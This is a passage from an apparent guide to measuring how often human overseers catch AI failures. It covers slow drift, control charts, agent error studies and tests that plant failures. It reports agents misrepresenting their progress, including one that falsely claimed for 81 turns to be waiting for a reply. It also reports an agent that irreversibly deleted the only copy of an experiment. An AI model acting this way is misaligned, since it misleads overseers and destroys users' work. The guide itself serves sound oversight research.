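| Human attention | How much monitoring people do when nothing seems wrong | Hours per day, or the gap between checkups |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure once she has found it | 0 (impossible) to 5 |

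The definition of attention matters most for slow failures. Many organisations would put ten engineers on a problem within an hour of an alarm, but a slow failure may not set one off, so only routine monitoring counts as attention. A single refusal and a rise in refusals need separate scores for time delay, because the first takes effect at once and the second takes months to do most of its damage.

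The guide doesn't convert these scores into probabilities, and there is no obvious way to multiply by an observability of 3. But time delay and attention are both measured in time, and together they limit the catch rate. If overseers check at regular intervals and a failure can start at any point between checks, the chance that a check happens soon enough is at most

(time available − response time) / interval between checks,

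or 100% if that is greater than one. With monthly checks, 12 days available and 2 days to respond, the limit is 10/30, or one in three. A more skilful checker can't raise it, but checking more often can.

### Slow failures meet more checks

The same formula explains why slow failures are in one respect easier to catch. Doctors know this effect from screening and call it *length-biased sampling*. A slow-growing tumour spends longer in the stage where a scan can find it but the patient has no symptoms, so a periodic scan is more likely to fall within that stage.

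Suppose a clinic scans people every two years. Fast tumours are detectable for six months before they cause symptoms, and slow ones for four years. Scans can then catch a quarter of the fast tumours and all of the slow ones before symptoms appear. If the two kinds are equally common and the scan never misses a detectable tumour, 80% of the tumours it finds are slow.

An audit of an AI system on a single day is biased even more strongly toward long failures. If 12 failures a year last a week each and another 12 last six months each, an average of six long failures and about 0.25 short ones are in progress on any given day, so about 96% of the failures the audit could find are long.

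The benefits office has more chances to notice a gradual rise in refusals than a fault that comes and goes within a day. But a list of the failures its audits have found would make the audits look better than they are, because they miss most short failures. The medical comparison could also mislead, because slow tumours tend to be less dangerous, while an AI failure that builds up over a year can do more harm than one that is over in a week.

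### Why 26 looks may be worth far fewer

Having more opportunities to notice doesn't help much if each one is nearly the same as the last. Suppose an overseer reviews a system once a week and has a 5% chance each time of noticing that something has gone wrong. If the looks are independent and all failures are alike, her chance of noticing within 26 weeks is

1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%.

Now suppose that half the failures have a 10% chance of being noticed at each look and the other half have none. The average chance at the first look is still 5%, but she notices only

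½ × (1 − 0.90²⁶) = 47%

of the failures within 26 weeks. With more time, the gap widens:

| Weekly looks | All failures have a 5% chance | Half have 10%, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 13 | 49% | 37% |
| 26 | 74% | 47% |
| 52 | 93% | 50% |

After four weeks (the first row), the two situations look almost the same, and a trial with 100 failures couldn't reliably distinguish them. Someone who ran that trial and extrapolated the result to a year would predict a catch rate of 93% when the true rate might be 50%.

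The explanation is selection, as in the previous section, but here the filter is the overseer's own earlier looks. After 26 weeks she has noticed nearly all the failures she is able to notice, and about 94% of the remaining ones are failures she can't notice. Her chance of noticing a remaining failure at the next look has therefore dropped from 5% to 0.6%.

Some failures have no chance of discovery. Williams and Yampolskiy describe *bursting*, a problem with the adaptive controllers that engineers began to use in the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. During long quiet periods, their input varied too little for them to estimate the machinery's behaviour correctly, so their settings drifted while the machinery ran smoothly. Then the system suddenly started to oscillate. An operator could have checked the output every day during the quiet period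 without seeing anything wrong, because the only sign was in the settings.

The chance of noticing a failure can also change over time as people get used to things. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on disaster incubation theory, which holds that organisations with good safety records become complacent and gradually come to treat deviations as normal. They also cite Snook's term "practical drift" for the slow departure of local practice from written procedure. An overseer who compares this month's refusals with last month's may accept a level that would have shocked her a year ago. If her weekly chance of noticing a failure starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each week, she notices 38% of failures within 26 weeks. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the total never exceeds about 40%.

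On the other hand, a growing failure may become easier to see. Suppose the overseer's chance of noticing it rises by an equal amount every week, from 0.4% in the first week to 9.6% in the last, averaging 5%. She notices 74% of failures within 26 weeks, the same as with a constant 5% chance, but she notices most of them late. If the harm becomes permanent after 13 weeks, she notices only 29% in time, compared with 49% when the chance is constant.

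### Experiments on gradual change

People can miss a large change even when they are looking for it, if it happens slowly. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed one group photographs in which an object faded in, faded out or changed colour over 12 seconds. The participants knew that something would change and tried to click on it at the end. A second group saw the original photograph, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered version. A third group, in a control experiment, saw the altered photograph replace the original instantly. A fourth group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what would change.

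| How the change happened | Found object that appeared or vanished | Found object that changed colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Guess from one photograph | 16% | 20% |

When the change was slowed down, viewers' detection rate fell by about 33 percentage points for objects that appeared or disappeared and 61 points for colour changes. Watching the whole change happen gave no clear advantage over having a blank screen hide it. For objects, the difference between the two could easily be chance. For colours, viewers who watched the change did worse, though with 12 people in each group this result only just reached statistical significance.

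Simons and colleagues suggest that half-faded objects alerted viewers to the change because something like a transparent chimney looks wrong, whereas a car halfway between red and blue looks like an ordinary purple car. If they are right, slow failures are hardest to notice when every intermediate stage is plausible, as when a refusal rate gradually rises.

They also have a more speculative explanation for the colour result. People who watched the change happen may have expected it to catch their eye, and so didn't bother to memorise the photograph. One participant in a pilot study found a better method, which was to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the end, and compare the final version with her memory. An overseer can do the same more reliably by saving a sample of the system's early output and comparing it with the current output from time to time.

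A drift may go unnoticed even when it is large. The altered area ranged from less than 1% of the photograph to about 12%, and its size was almost unrelated to how often people found the change.

Drivers seem to cope better with slow failures, at least when they can see the edges of the road. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) put 20 staff and students in a driving simulator. An automated car followed a bend and then began to drift without warning, and the participants had to take over before it left the road. The car would have left the road after about 2.2 seconds in the most severe failures and after more than 19 seconds in the mildest.

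Participants used most of the extra time. Each additional second available delayed their response by about 0.64 seconds and added about 0.36 seconds to their safety margin. According to the researchers' model, an average driver with 3 seconds available takes over after 1.6 seconds, leaving 1.4. With 8 seconds available, the driver takes over after 4.8, leaving 3.2. Response times also varied more when the failure was mild.

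A milder failure was therefore safer, but by much less than the extra time would suggest. An estimate will probably be too optimistic if it assumes overseers will respond as fast to a slow failure as to a sudden one and counts all the remaining time as a safety margin. It is hard to say how large this error would be for failures that take months, because those in the experiment played out over seconds.

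The test conditions also favored the participants. They expected failures, because the car drifted at least slightly in every trial, and they had no traffic to distract them. They left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. Mole and colleagues regard the risks they calculated from these data as a lower bound. In their model, drivers who reacted one second later, roughly the delay that surprise adds in studies of planned handovers, would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures on typical bends.

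The drivers could see at every moment how far the car was from where it should be, while the people looking at photographs could compare the picture only with their memory of how it looked at the start. That may be why slowness helped the drivers and not the viewers, although the tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Adding up weak evidence

Mole and colleagues think drivers may respond to the total error they have seen, so that a small error over a long time counts as much as a large one over a short time. Factories have applied the same idea to quality control for decades, and it works on AI systems too.

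Suppose the benefits office re-examines a random 400 of its system's decisions every week. Normally 10% are wrong, and the weekly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the true error rate then rises to 11.5%, a reviewer who reads one decision at a time will see about one extra error in every 67 decisions, which she is very unlikely to notice.

The office could put the weekly figures on a *Shewhart chart*, which raises an alarm when a figure lies more than three standard deviations from the usual average, which here means above 14.5%. When nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 samples, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)* by SigmaXL, a statistical software company. But SigmaXL calculates that the chart takes an average of 44 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so the office would wait about ten months.

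A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. If z is the distance of the latest figure above the usual average, in standard deviations, then

new total = old total + z − k, or zero if that is negative.

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h, and a second total does the same for downward shifts. The allowance k makes the total fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that setting k to half the shift one wants to detect gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is ½. With h set to 5, a false alarm then occurs about once in 465 samples, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

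After a shift of one standard deviation, the total grows by an average of 1 − ½ per sample, so it should pass 5 after about ten samples. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives a more careful answer. The average number of samples before an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ²,

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. (When Δ is zero, the answer is b².) With Δ = 0.5 and b = 6.166, this comes to 10.3. Applied to a process that hasn't changed, the formula gives one false alarm in 469 samples, close to the published 465.

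| Shift in the average | Samples to an alarm, Shewhart chart | Samples to an alarm, cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 | 38 |
| One standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative chart detects the small shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, without raising more false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for large, sudden shifts, and many organisations could reasonably run both.

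If the office makes 10,000 decisions a week, the rise in its error rate from 10% to 11.5% adds 150 wrong decisions a week. On average, about 6,600 of these accumulate before the Shewhart chart raises an alarm, compared with about 1,550 for the cumulative chart. The time to detection also varies widely. A Shewhart chart would detect this shift within 13 weeks only about a quarter of the time, and one time in ten it would need more than 100 weeks.

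These figures assume a sudden shift that then stays the same. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the method for gradual drift, but the office then has to choose its baseline carefully. If the error rate rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every week, and each week is compared with the average from before the drift began, the cumulative chart gives an alarm after about 15 weeks. If the office instead compares each week with the average of the previous eight, the baseline rises along with the error rate, and the new figure is only 0.45 standard deviations above it, however long the drift has lasted. That is less than the allowance of ½, so the cumulative total tends to shrink, and an alarm depends on random variation. By Siegmund's formula it would take about 47 weeks, by which time the error rate would have risen by nearly five standard deviations.

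A chart also adds up only the evidence that people collect. The line will stay flat if the people who re-examine the 400 decisions become more lenient as the system gets worse, or if they have shared a blind spot from the start.

### Three weeks from the first bug to an investigation

Anthropic had to pick out a weak signal of this kind in 2025, when infrastructure bugs made some of its Claude models' responses worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) is the company's own account. The dates for two of the bugs come from a notice on Anthropic's status page, which Willison quoted on 9 September in *Anthropic status* (2025).

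| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A bug starts to degrade a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 responses |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse responses |
| 26 August | Another bug starts to affect some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 responses |
| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 29 August | The first bug's impact begins to grow |
| 4 and 5 September | The two bugs end |
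| By 9 September | Anthropic discloses both on its status page |
| 12 September | Anthropic says it has identified the root causes and deployed mitigations |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |

Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. Their early reports looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and Anthropic began to investigate only when the reports became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

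The detection delay depends on who has to notice the problem. Some users suspected one within days. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation, and longer to find the bugs. The public notice came after 35 days, a figure that combines the time the company needed to discover the first bug with the time it needed to fix and announce it. A single date in an incident report could refer to any of these events, so it is worth checking which one.

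A user who received a bad answer in August could not tell whether a bug had caused it, because the model sometimes gave bad answers even without one. Only someone who pooled the complaints could see a pattern. A cumulative chart of complaints might have shown it sooner, depending on how far complaints rose above their usual level while the first bug affected only a small percentage of requests.

The three-week delay comes from a single known incident, so it can't serve as a typical delay. Lists of incidents also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest delays.

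### Errors in long agent runs

A failure can develop gradually over an AI agent's steps and still take only a few minutes. Each step builds on the ones before, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything that follows without any single step looking alarming.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated company. The agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who checked at almost any point would have seen an agent waiting for an answer.

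The largest study of such mistakes, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still completed the task 30.5% of the time after making one. In 38.5% of cases they never acknowledged the mistake, according to the AI models that the researchers used to read the agents' reasoning. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

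Mistakes came in clusters. In programming, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the chance of a mistake depended only on the step before, a streak of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in programming and 2.4 in computer use. Programming runs average 28 steps and computer-use runs 33, so an overseer who occasionally checks a random step in a run that will fail would see a step that seems fine most of the time.

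Checking the end of the run works no better. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. An overseer who reads only the agent's final action therefore sees no sign of a problem in about five out of six failures, unless she tests the result.

The log often contains evidence of a mistake before a run fails. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the larger of their two collections, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 30-step run, that would mean a mistake around step 5 and a visible failure about 20 steps later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried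 on.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in a different form. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated the mistake. A person who interrupts an agent needs to identify the false belief, and her response time should include doing so.

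Wang and colleagues estimated that human review could have caught about a third of these failures, and that an independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught about three-quarters. Both figures are opinions about what would have happened, because nobody re-ran the agents with a reviewer in place. An AI model did all the annotation, and there was no comparison between human annotators. In the runs where a person had previously labeled the origin of the error, the model placed it within one step of that label 59% of the time.

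Neither study tested human overseers, so we can't get a catch rate from them. They do suggest that a review partway through a long run, comparing the agent's beliefs with its log, is more likely to find a clue to a failure than a glance at the last step.

Some mistakes can't be undone even one step later, so only a check before the agent acts can count as catching them. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible.

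## Testing overseers with planted failures

Borrowed figures and corrections are of limited use because they are based on other people's overseers. An organisation can also measure its own overseers by inserting known failures into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The testers know where each *planted failure* is, so they can count the misses, which is rarely possible with natural failures.

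Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. *Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets a message saying whether she missed the threat, found it, or raised an alarm when the system had added nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Real threats are so rare that, without TIP, an airport would have almost no data on how many its screeners catch. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before she can go back to work.

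### Choosing the failures

The choice of failures affects the result more than anything else in the test. The main options are to invent errors, reuse past incidents, or collect natural failures that got past the real automated checks.

Invented errors are easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly what is wrong, can vary the difficulty, and can include disasters that haven't happened yet. But they may not resemble real errors, even after years of refinement. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their own airport, each with a fictional threat projected into it. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, including 65% of those that showed loose items in a tray but only 8% of those that showed a bag. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object,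 such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overestimate how many real threats screeners would catch. Unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, could alone have raised the figure by at most about six points. Even if screeners caught every one of them, they must have caught (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%, of the realistic ones. This calculation doesn't cover threats that a real attacker has hidden with care.

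Past incidents are real, and managers find them hard to dismiss. But they are probably easier to catch than other failures, because somebody already noticed them. Overseers may also remember them, so a reviewer who catches a well-known bug from last year may be relying more on memory than on skill at spotting failures.

Natural failures that passed the automated checks are the best stand-in for the failures that will reach the overseer. To collect them, the tester runs the real checks on a random sample of the AI system's real output, then asks experts to examine everything that passes, much more thoroughly than an overseer could. Because the checks have already removed what they would remove in ordinary use, the resulting estimate doesn't need to be corrected for their effect.

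Collecting failures this way takes a lot of expert time. If 1% of the output that passes the checks contains a failure, the experts have to examine about 2,900 items to find 29. The collection also leaves out failures that the experts miss. Suppose 100 failures passed the checks and the experts find 80 of them. If the overseer would catch half of those 80 but only a tenth of the other 20, the test will give a catch rate of 50%, when the true rate is 42%. The experts can narrow this gap by using methods the overseer doesn't have, such as recalculating results from the original data or waiting to see how a decision turned out, but they can't close it because no test can include a failure that nobody has found.

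A sensible test would use natural failures for its main estimate and add invented ones to cover harmful actions too rare to collect. The tester should report the two catch rates separately, since an average would depend on how many failures of each kind the test included.

If overseers catch nearly every planted failure, the failures may have been too easy. A more specific check is to give someone outside the test a mixture of planted and natural failures and ask her to pick out the planted ones. If she does better than chance, overseers may also be able to recognise planted failures without understanding what is wrong. Inserting a failure convincingly gets harder as the material gets more complicated. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, describes the difficulty of extending TIP from flat images to three-dimensional scans.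 An AI agent's log poses a similar problem, because every later step has to be consistent with the planted failure.

### Grading how subtle each failure is

Grading planted failures by subtlety lets the tester see how quickly the catch rate falls as failures become harder to notice. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide a good design to copy in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, although they tested AI reviewers, not people. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent scientific papers, using four types of error (citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems) and three levels for each type (subtle, clear and blatant). For example, a subtle numerical error changed a second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100.

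The researchers made four copies of each paper, one clean and three with errors. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, and each type appeared once at each of three levels of subtlety across the three copies (one paper had too little mathematics for this). An unusually easy or difficult paper therefore affected all three levels about equally, which let the researchers separate the effect of an error's subtlety from the effect of the paper.

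Testing humans with this design requires giving different copies of a paper to different reviewers, because anyone who saw two copies could find the errors by comparing them.

The labels record what the designers intended, which may differ from what reviewers find hard. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their levels aren't comparable across types, so a subtle citation error may be much harder to find than a subtle numerical one. The alternative is to grade each failure by how often people miss it. Riz à Porta and colleagues did this with a year of airport records, dividing the number of times screeners missed each threat image by the number of times the system showed it, which averaged 376. An organisation with less data could run a small pilot, but its participants should not take part in the test. Otherwise a failure they missed by bad luck would count both as subtle and as a miss.

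The tester should grade harm separately from subtlety. If all the harmful failures she plants are blatant, the test won't measure how often overseers catch failures that are both harmful and hard to see. If the catch rate doesn't fall as the subtlety grade rises, the grades are probably measuring something other than subtlety.

### How often to plant them

Testing a reviewer with realistically rare failures takes a long time. If she checks 40 items a day and one item in 100 contains a planted failure, she will need 2,900 items, or about 15 working weeks, to get through 29 planted failures. At one in five, she could finish in under four days, but failures that frequent would inflate her catch rate.

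One solution is to use more people. If 29 reviewers each check 100 items, including one planted failure, the test takes two and a half days. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts did this, showing each tester a single dangerous command. The result describes the group but gives almost no information about any one reviewer.

Another approach is to randomly assign overseers to two groups and plant failures at a different frequency in each, such as 2% and 10% of items. If both groups catch the same share, rarity may not matter much for this work. If the group with fewer planted failures catches a smaller share, overseers probably catch an even smaller share of failures that are rarer still.

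Airports avoid the problem by never ending the test. One purpose of TIP is to show screeners threats more often so that they stay ready to see them, and this extra alertness is part of their normal work. An organisation that oversees AI could also plant failures permanently. Its measured catch rate would then be valid only while the planting continues, and only if overseers can't tell planted failures from natural ones. If they can, they may become very good at spotting planted failures without getting better at spotting natural ones.

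### Keeping the timing secret

Overseers may know that the organisation plants failures, but they shouldn't know when. The tester should choose the positions at random, because people soon notice a pattern, such as a failure every Monday or in every fiftieth item. Supervisors can also give the schedule away, so it is safer if they don't know it either.

A leak tends to make the catch rate rise during the test. If false alarms rise too, overseers have probably become more suspicious of everything. If false alarms stay flat, overseers may have learned to recognise the planted failures, or they may have become more skilled. Adding a few new failures from a different source can help distinguish these two explanations, since real skill should carry over to them.

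### Recording catches and false alarms

For each planted failure, the tester should record when it appeared, when the overseer flagged it, what she thought was wrong, what she did, and whether that would have worked before the deadline. A reviewer who rejects a program because its variable names are confusing has not caught the security hole in it. Scorers need a written rule for such cases before the test begins, and where possible they shouldn't know how subtle each failure was meant to be.

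False alarms need as much care, because items without a planted failure may still contain a natural one. When the AI reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark criticised papers with no planted errors, AI judges classified each criticism as a real problem, a false alarm or ambiguous. A test of human overseers needs the same step, or it will penalise them for finding natural failures.

The benchmark's "false-positive rate" is the share of criticisms of clean papers that the judges ruled false. Skepthical, the researchers' reviewing system, scored 2.8% on the astrophysics papers, or about three of its 106 criticisms. This rate also differs from the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory, which is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly rejects and is needed to calculate d′.

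### How many failures a test needs

If an overseer's true catch rate is C, she will catch n independent failures in a row with probability Cⁿ. To support a claim with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. This gives a lower limit of

C = 0.05^(1/n).

A perfect score on 20 failures therefore supports a catch rate of about 86%, on 29 it supports 90%, and on 299 it supports 99%. Aerospace companies use the same calculation to test people who inspect metal parts for cracks. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has demonstrated a detection rate of at least 90%. Any misses raise the number of failures required:

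| Catch rate to support, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to decide on the number of planted failures in advance. ASTM describes a procedure in which an inspector who misses one crack out of 29 may try 17 more, and passes if she finds them all. The total matches the 46 in the table, but she has had two chances to pass. An inspector whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would pass 4.7% of the time with the first round alone and 7.2% of the time with the second chance included, so the confidence is closer to 93% than 95%.

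The car industry has a similar rule for showing that ordinary drivers can cope when a driver-assistance system makes a mistake. The rule comes from a code of practice that grew out of three European projects between 1998 and 2008, according to L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). Under the code, a test in which all 20 drivers control the situation is enough to show that at least 85% of drivers can. The arithmetic is sound (the exact figure is 86%), but the test is poor at distinguishing good systems from very good ones. If 90% of drivers can cope, a group of 20 has a 12% chance of a perfect score. The chance rises to 36% if 95% can cope and 82% if 99% can, so nearly one in five systems at the 99% level would fail. A pass is also no evidence that a system has reached that level.

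Perfect scores are an unrealistic goal for most people who oversee AI. An overseer who catches two-thirds of failures, near the top of the published range, has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of catching 20 in a row. Tests should aim instead for a reasonably narrow estimate of the catch rate. If an overseer's catch rate is around 40%, about 92 independent failures will give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way.

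The usual textbook margin of error is unreliable in small tests, and Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022) note in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data* that inspection tests are commonly too small to use it. If an inspector catches 29 flaws out of 29, the textbook margin is zero, as if the test had proved that the inspector never misses. The Clopper-Pearson method, which ASTM uses, instead gives a lower limit of 90% for the detection rate.

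### Many reviewers, few failures

All these numbers assume independent trials. Twenty reviewers who each judge the same five failures produce 100 judgments, but if one failure is almost invisible, nearly all of them will miss it together. The test then contains about as much information as a smaller number of independent judgments:

effective number = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of reviewers who judge each failure, and ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' results on the same failure.

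In *Looks Fine to Me*, 71 judgments covered only six silent defects. The spread between the defects implies a ρ of about 0.14, so those 71 judgments were worth about 28 independent ones. If 100 programmers had judged each defect, the 600 judgments would have been worth about 40. Adding even more programmers could not have raised the figure above 42.

If 29 reviewers all catch the same planted failure, the result shows that people can catch that failure, but it doesn't establish a 90% catch rate for failures in general. The opposite mistake is to give many failures to one reviewer and treat her result as typical of her colleagues. Koh (2018), in *Contributions to the design and analysis of nondestructive evaluation experiments*, points out that an average over all inspections doesn't show how poor some of them are. If half of a company's reviewers catch 95% of failures and half catch 45%,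 the average is 70%, which is 25 points away from every reviewer's actual rate.

It is usually better to plant many different failures and have a few people judge each one. The margin of error should also account for judgments that share a failure or a reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated theirs by drawing a random sample of whole papers, allowing repeats, 2,000 times and recomputing the detection rate each time. A test with people should resample both the failures and the reviewers this way. Treating every judgment as independent makes the margin too narrow, and the result of the next test, with different failures, may well fall outside it.

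### Fitting the catch rate to subtlety

With graded failures, the tester can fit a curve instead of calculating a separate rate for each grade. A common choice is *logistic regression*, which assumes that

ln(C / (1 − C)) = a − b × subtlety.

The constant a sets the catch rate for the easiest failures, and b sets how fast the rate falls as the grade rises. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of failures at grade 1, 70% at grade 2 and 40% at grade 3. A curve with a = 3.5 and b = 1.3 fits these results almost exactly. It gives a catch rate of 56% for a failure halfway between grades 2 and 3, which is reasonable if the grades are evenly spaced.

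The same curve predicts a 15% detection rate at grade 4, but the tester has no evidence for that figure. Grade 4 failures might leave no cue at, in which case reviewers would flag them no more often than sound items. The curve's 97% for failures one grade easier than any in the test is just as untrustworthy, because reviewers may miss one item in ten through inattention, however obvious the failure is. The metal inspection standard for this kind of analysis, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, restricts it to a known range of flaw sizes.

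This matters more for AI failures than for cracks in metal, because a crack can be measured in millimetres while subtlety has no natural unit. Nobody can say how far beyond grade 3 a new failure lies, so a tester who needs a detection rate for very subtle failures has to plant some.

One curve rarely fits all types of failure. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of numerical errors but 47% of citation errors. Three grades are also too few to check the shape of a curve, and five or six would be better, because almost any smooth curve can be fitted closely to three points.

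According to AFGROW, the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve of detection probability against crack size because it is more useful, while NASA tests its suppliers on cracks of one fixed size. For AI oversight, the curve helps to compare tools or find where reviewers begin to struggle. If a safety argument depends on one type of failure, it is simpler to plant many failures of that type and count how many the reviewers catch.

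### A drift planted over weeks

To test whether overseers notice a slow change, the tester has to plant one. Witt, Raisch and colleagues did this on a scale of seconds for the carmaker BMW in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Twenty people in Phoenix, Arizona, drove a car that steered itself. Twice during the trip, a trained safety driver in the passenger seat pressed a switch that made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. The researchers timed each response from the start of the drift, so the times include how long drivers took to notice it. Drivers reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and regained control every time.

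The result applies only to attentive drivers, because the safety driver never triggered a drift when someone was looking away. The drift without a warning always came second, after the drivers had learned that the car could fail. Even so, they reacted more slowly to it than to the first drift, which came with a warning. Several cars drifted far enough that a wheel crossed the lane marking, so fewer drifts would have counted as caught if the car had been required to stay in its lane.

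To test whether overseers notice a drift that lasts weeks, the benefits office from the previous section could alter the copies of decisions that its overseers see, while claimants receive the real ones. The share of wrong decisions in those copies might rise steadily from 10% to 16% over 12 weeks. The overseers would use their normal charts, samples and meetings. The tester would start each drift on a random date, vary its speed, and leave some teams with no drift. Any alarm from those teams would count as false, which would expose a team that simply reports a problem every month.

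The score is the detection delay, counted from the first altered decision. Suppose the office plants ten drifts. Overseers recognise six of them, after 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11 weeks, and miss the other four, which each last more than 12 weeks. The average delay for the six is 6.7 weeks, but the average for all ten is higher. If the office needs to recognise a drift within seven weeks to prevent permanent harm, its catch rate is four out of ten. Leaving out the missed drifts would raise it to four out of six.

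Sometimes the tester has to end a drift before anyone notices it, for example because the office replaces its software after five weeks. The tester then knows only that the delay would have been longer than five weeks. The *Kaplan–Meier method*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study, counts such a drift among those still unnoticed until the week it ended. Counting it as a miss would make the overseers look worse than they are, and dropping it would usually make them look better.

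Planted drifts take so long to run that a test will seldom include many. Even if overseers caught ten out of ten, the result would only support a catch rate of at least 74%, so a larger organisation should run planted drifts in several teams at once.

### Preventing harm from the test

A planted failure that an overseer misses must never take effect. TIP threats exist only on the screen, and Anthropic's dangerous commands never ran. In BMW's test, the safety driver had extra pedals and triggered a drift only when no vehicles or debris were beside the car. A company that plants errors in software should automatically block the altered version after the reviewer approves it.

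Someone outside the review team should keep a list of every planted item and confirm that each one has been removed, including any copies in backups, reports and training data, because a planted error left in place is a real error. If the test alters the data that overseers monitor, another person has to watch the real data, or the planted drift could hide a genuine one.

Planted failures can also cause harm less directly, by taking an overseer's time away from real ones. After enough tests, she may assume that a real alarm is another exercise. Overseers should therefore treat every failure as real until someone with access to the list of planted failures says otherwise, and that person should be available before anyone shuts down a hospital system because of a planted error.

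Overseers should agree beforehand to a period in which failures may appear at any time. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because people who expect a test tend to be more careful, but secret testing could damage the trust that makes them willing to report problems. Employees' agreement also means less if refusing could hurt their careers. They should know who will see individual results and what will happen to people who score badly. A handful of planted failures isn't enough for retraining decisions like those at airports. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using aggregated data.

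### Repeating the test after changes

A result applies to the AI system, checks, tools and staff in place during the test. Changing any of them is a reason to test again, because it can affect which failures reach the overseers or how well the overseers notice them. The tester should collect new natural failures after the change, since the old ones may no longer occur. It also helps to hold back some of the failures collected for the first test and use them in the retest. If overseers do worse on the new failures but equally well on the held-back ones, the failures have probably become harder. If they do worse on both, the overseers or their working conditions have changed.

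Small repeat tests can easily miss a decline in the catch rate. The tester needs about 200 independent failures in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. With 29 in each round, overseers could be missing twice as many failures as before, and the difference between the two results would probably still be within chance variation.

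## Estimating the catch rate from records of real use

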